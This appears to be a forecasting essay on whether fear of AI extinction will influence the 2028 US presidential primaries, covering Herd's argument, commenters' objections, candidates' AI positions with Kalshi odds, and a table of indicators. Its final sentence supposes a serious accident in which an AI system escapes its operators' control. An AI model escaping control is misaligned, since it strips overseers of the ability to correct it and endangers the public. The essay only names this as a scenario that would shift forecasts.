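In *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, Herd (2026) argues that people worried about extinction should try to elect a president from either party who shares their concern. The public already dislikes AI, he says, and will like it less after job losses and more accidents. Nearly every candidate will therefore sound cautious by the general election, so voters will have to pick out the sincere ones in the primaries. A sincere president could slow AI development with executive powers, without waiting for Congress. Campaigners would have until the end of 2027 to find or persuade suitable candidates.

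Herd cites a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which three times as many people were concerned about AI as were excited, and ten times as many preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation. Like the institute's 2023 poll, this one measured belief, not salience. Herd responds to doubts about salience by arguing that opinion can change suddenly. In January 2020, hardly anyone expected governments to shut down much of the economy over COVID, but they did so within weeks.

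In the strongest reply below the essay, a commenter predicted that AI would decide few primary votes. He thought voters would turn job losses into an argument about immigration and visas for skilled workers, and that most people would ignore hacking incidents that did not affect them. He said extinction warnings sound familiar to any successful politician, who has met dozens of groups that believe their own issue is the ultimate threat and has learned to tune them out. He advised campaigners to talk about harms that have already happened, such as discrimination by hiring software.

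Herd conceded that AI would probably not be among the public's top one or two concerns by the primaries. He thought it could still become as big a public concern as immigration, which would be enough to change what candidates said and whom they hired. Advisers who were truly worried about AI might then persuade a candidate who had at first only repeated a popular line. Another commenter suggested that a president who came to see AI as a threat to his own family's survival would act regardless of the polls.

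Another commenter listed the leading contenders, with their chances of becoming president on Kalshi. The summaries of their views are one person's reading.

| Possible candidate | Chance on Kalshi | Position on AI, according to the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| JD Vance | 22% | Thinks AI will be very important, but tends to dismiss safety concerns |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | 13% | Wants to halt data centre building and chip exports, but calls AI a bubble |
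| Marco Rubio | 13% | Has said almost nothing about AI |
| Jon Ossoff | 11% | Has pressed for screening of DNA orders to prevent AI-assisted bioweapons |
| Gavin Newsom | 9% | Vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 |

Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, is the clearest case of AI becoming a political issue for reasons other than existential risk. Her proposal might slow AI development more than any other leading contender's. According to the commenter, she sees AI mainly as an issue of corporate power, deepfakes and deportations, while her ally Senator Bernie Sanders often talks about existential risk. If she ran and won on this policy, people who fear extinction from AI would get much of what they want, even though she doesn't share their concern.

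People who expect AI to dominate the 2028 election mostly do not have extinction in mind either. McGuire, who predicts that AI will be the election's most important issue, calculates that the best models will be 250 times more capable by then if their abilities keep doubling every four months. He expects voters to react to lost jobs, hacking, engineered viruses, government surveillance and fear of falling behind China militarily. Viruses and hacking are catastrophic risks, but he does not mention extinction or loss of control. He considers a "draconian pause" as politically unsustainable as having almost no regulation. Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* (2026) discusses the arrival of superintelligence, but as a problem for the federal budget, because the national debt would leave less money to support displaced workers.

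Judging by the midterms, jobs and data centres are much more likely than extinction to shape the 2028 primaries, because candidates can offer voters something definite on both. Herd's argument is more convincing about what candidates may learn from their staff than about how people will vote. His claim that candidates will become cautious by default is also doubtful for Republicans, because Trump was calling the danger a hoax in September 2026, when AI was already unpopular.

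### Events that would move the forecasts

| Question | Would raise the forecast | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Concern goes mainstream | Pollsters and broadcasters treating AI as a standard election issue | Another year without a clear change in the polls |
| State of the Union | A president claiming credit for an agreement with China on controlling superintelligence | An address in 2027 or 2028 that covers AI only as an economic success |
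| AI against abortion, Alexander's judgement | AI super PACs raising more for 2028 than they did for the midterms | A Supreme Court ruling or federal bill that revives the fight over abortion |
| AI against abortion, Gallup | Several months in a row at 2 percent or more for technology | A rise in the number of people naming abortion |
| Share naming AI in January 2028 | A reading of about 5 percent by mid-2027 | Readings still near 1 percent at that point |
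| Top five issues | Gallup adding AI to its list and many voters rating it "extremely important" | Gallup leaving AI off the list |
| Pause or nationalisation | A candidate with a place in the primary debates endorsing either | Leading candidates settling on safety tests or limits on data centres |
| Mentions in the first debate | Moderators asking about AI in the primary debates | Primary debates that ignore it, as most did in 2023 |
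| AI against climate change | A single survey that asks about extinction from both and finds AI ahead | The same survey finding climate change ahead |

A wave of layoffs that employers openly blamed on AI would raise most of the forecasts about AI in general, but it would give a president no particular reason to mention extinction. A serious accident in which an AI system escaped its operators' control would be more likely to change the State of the Union forecast.
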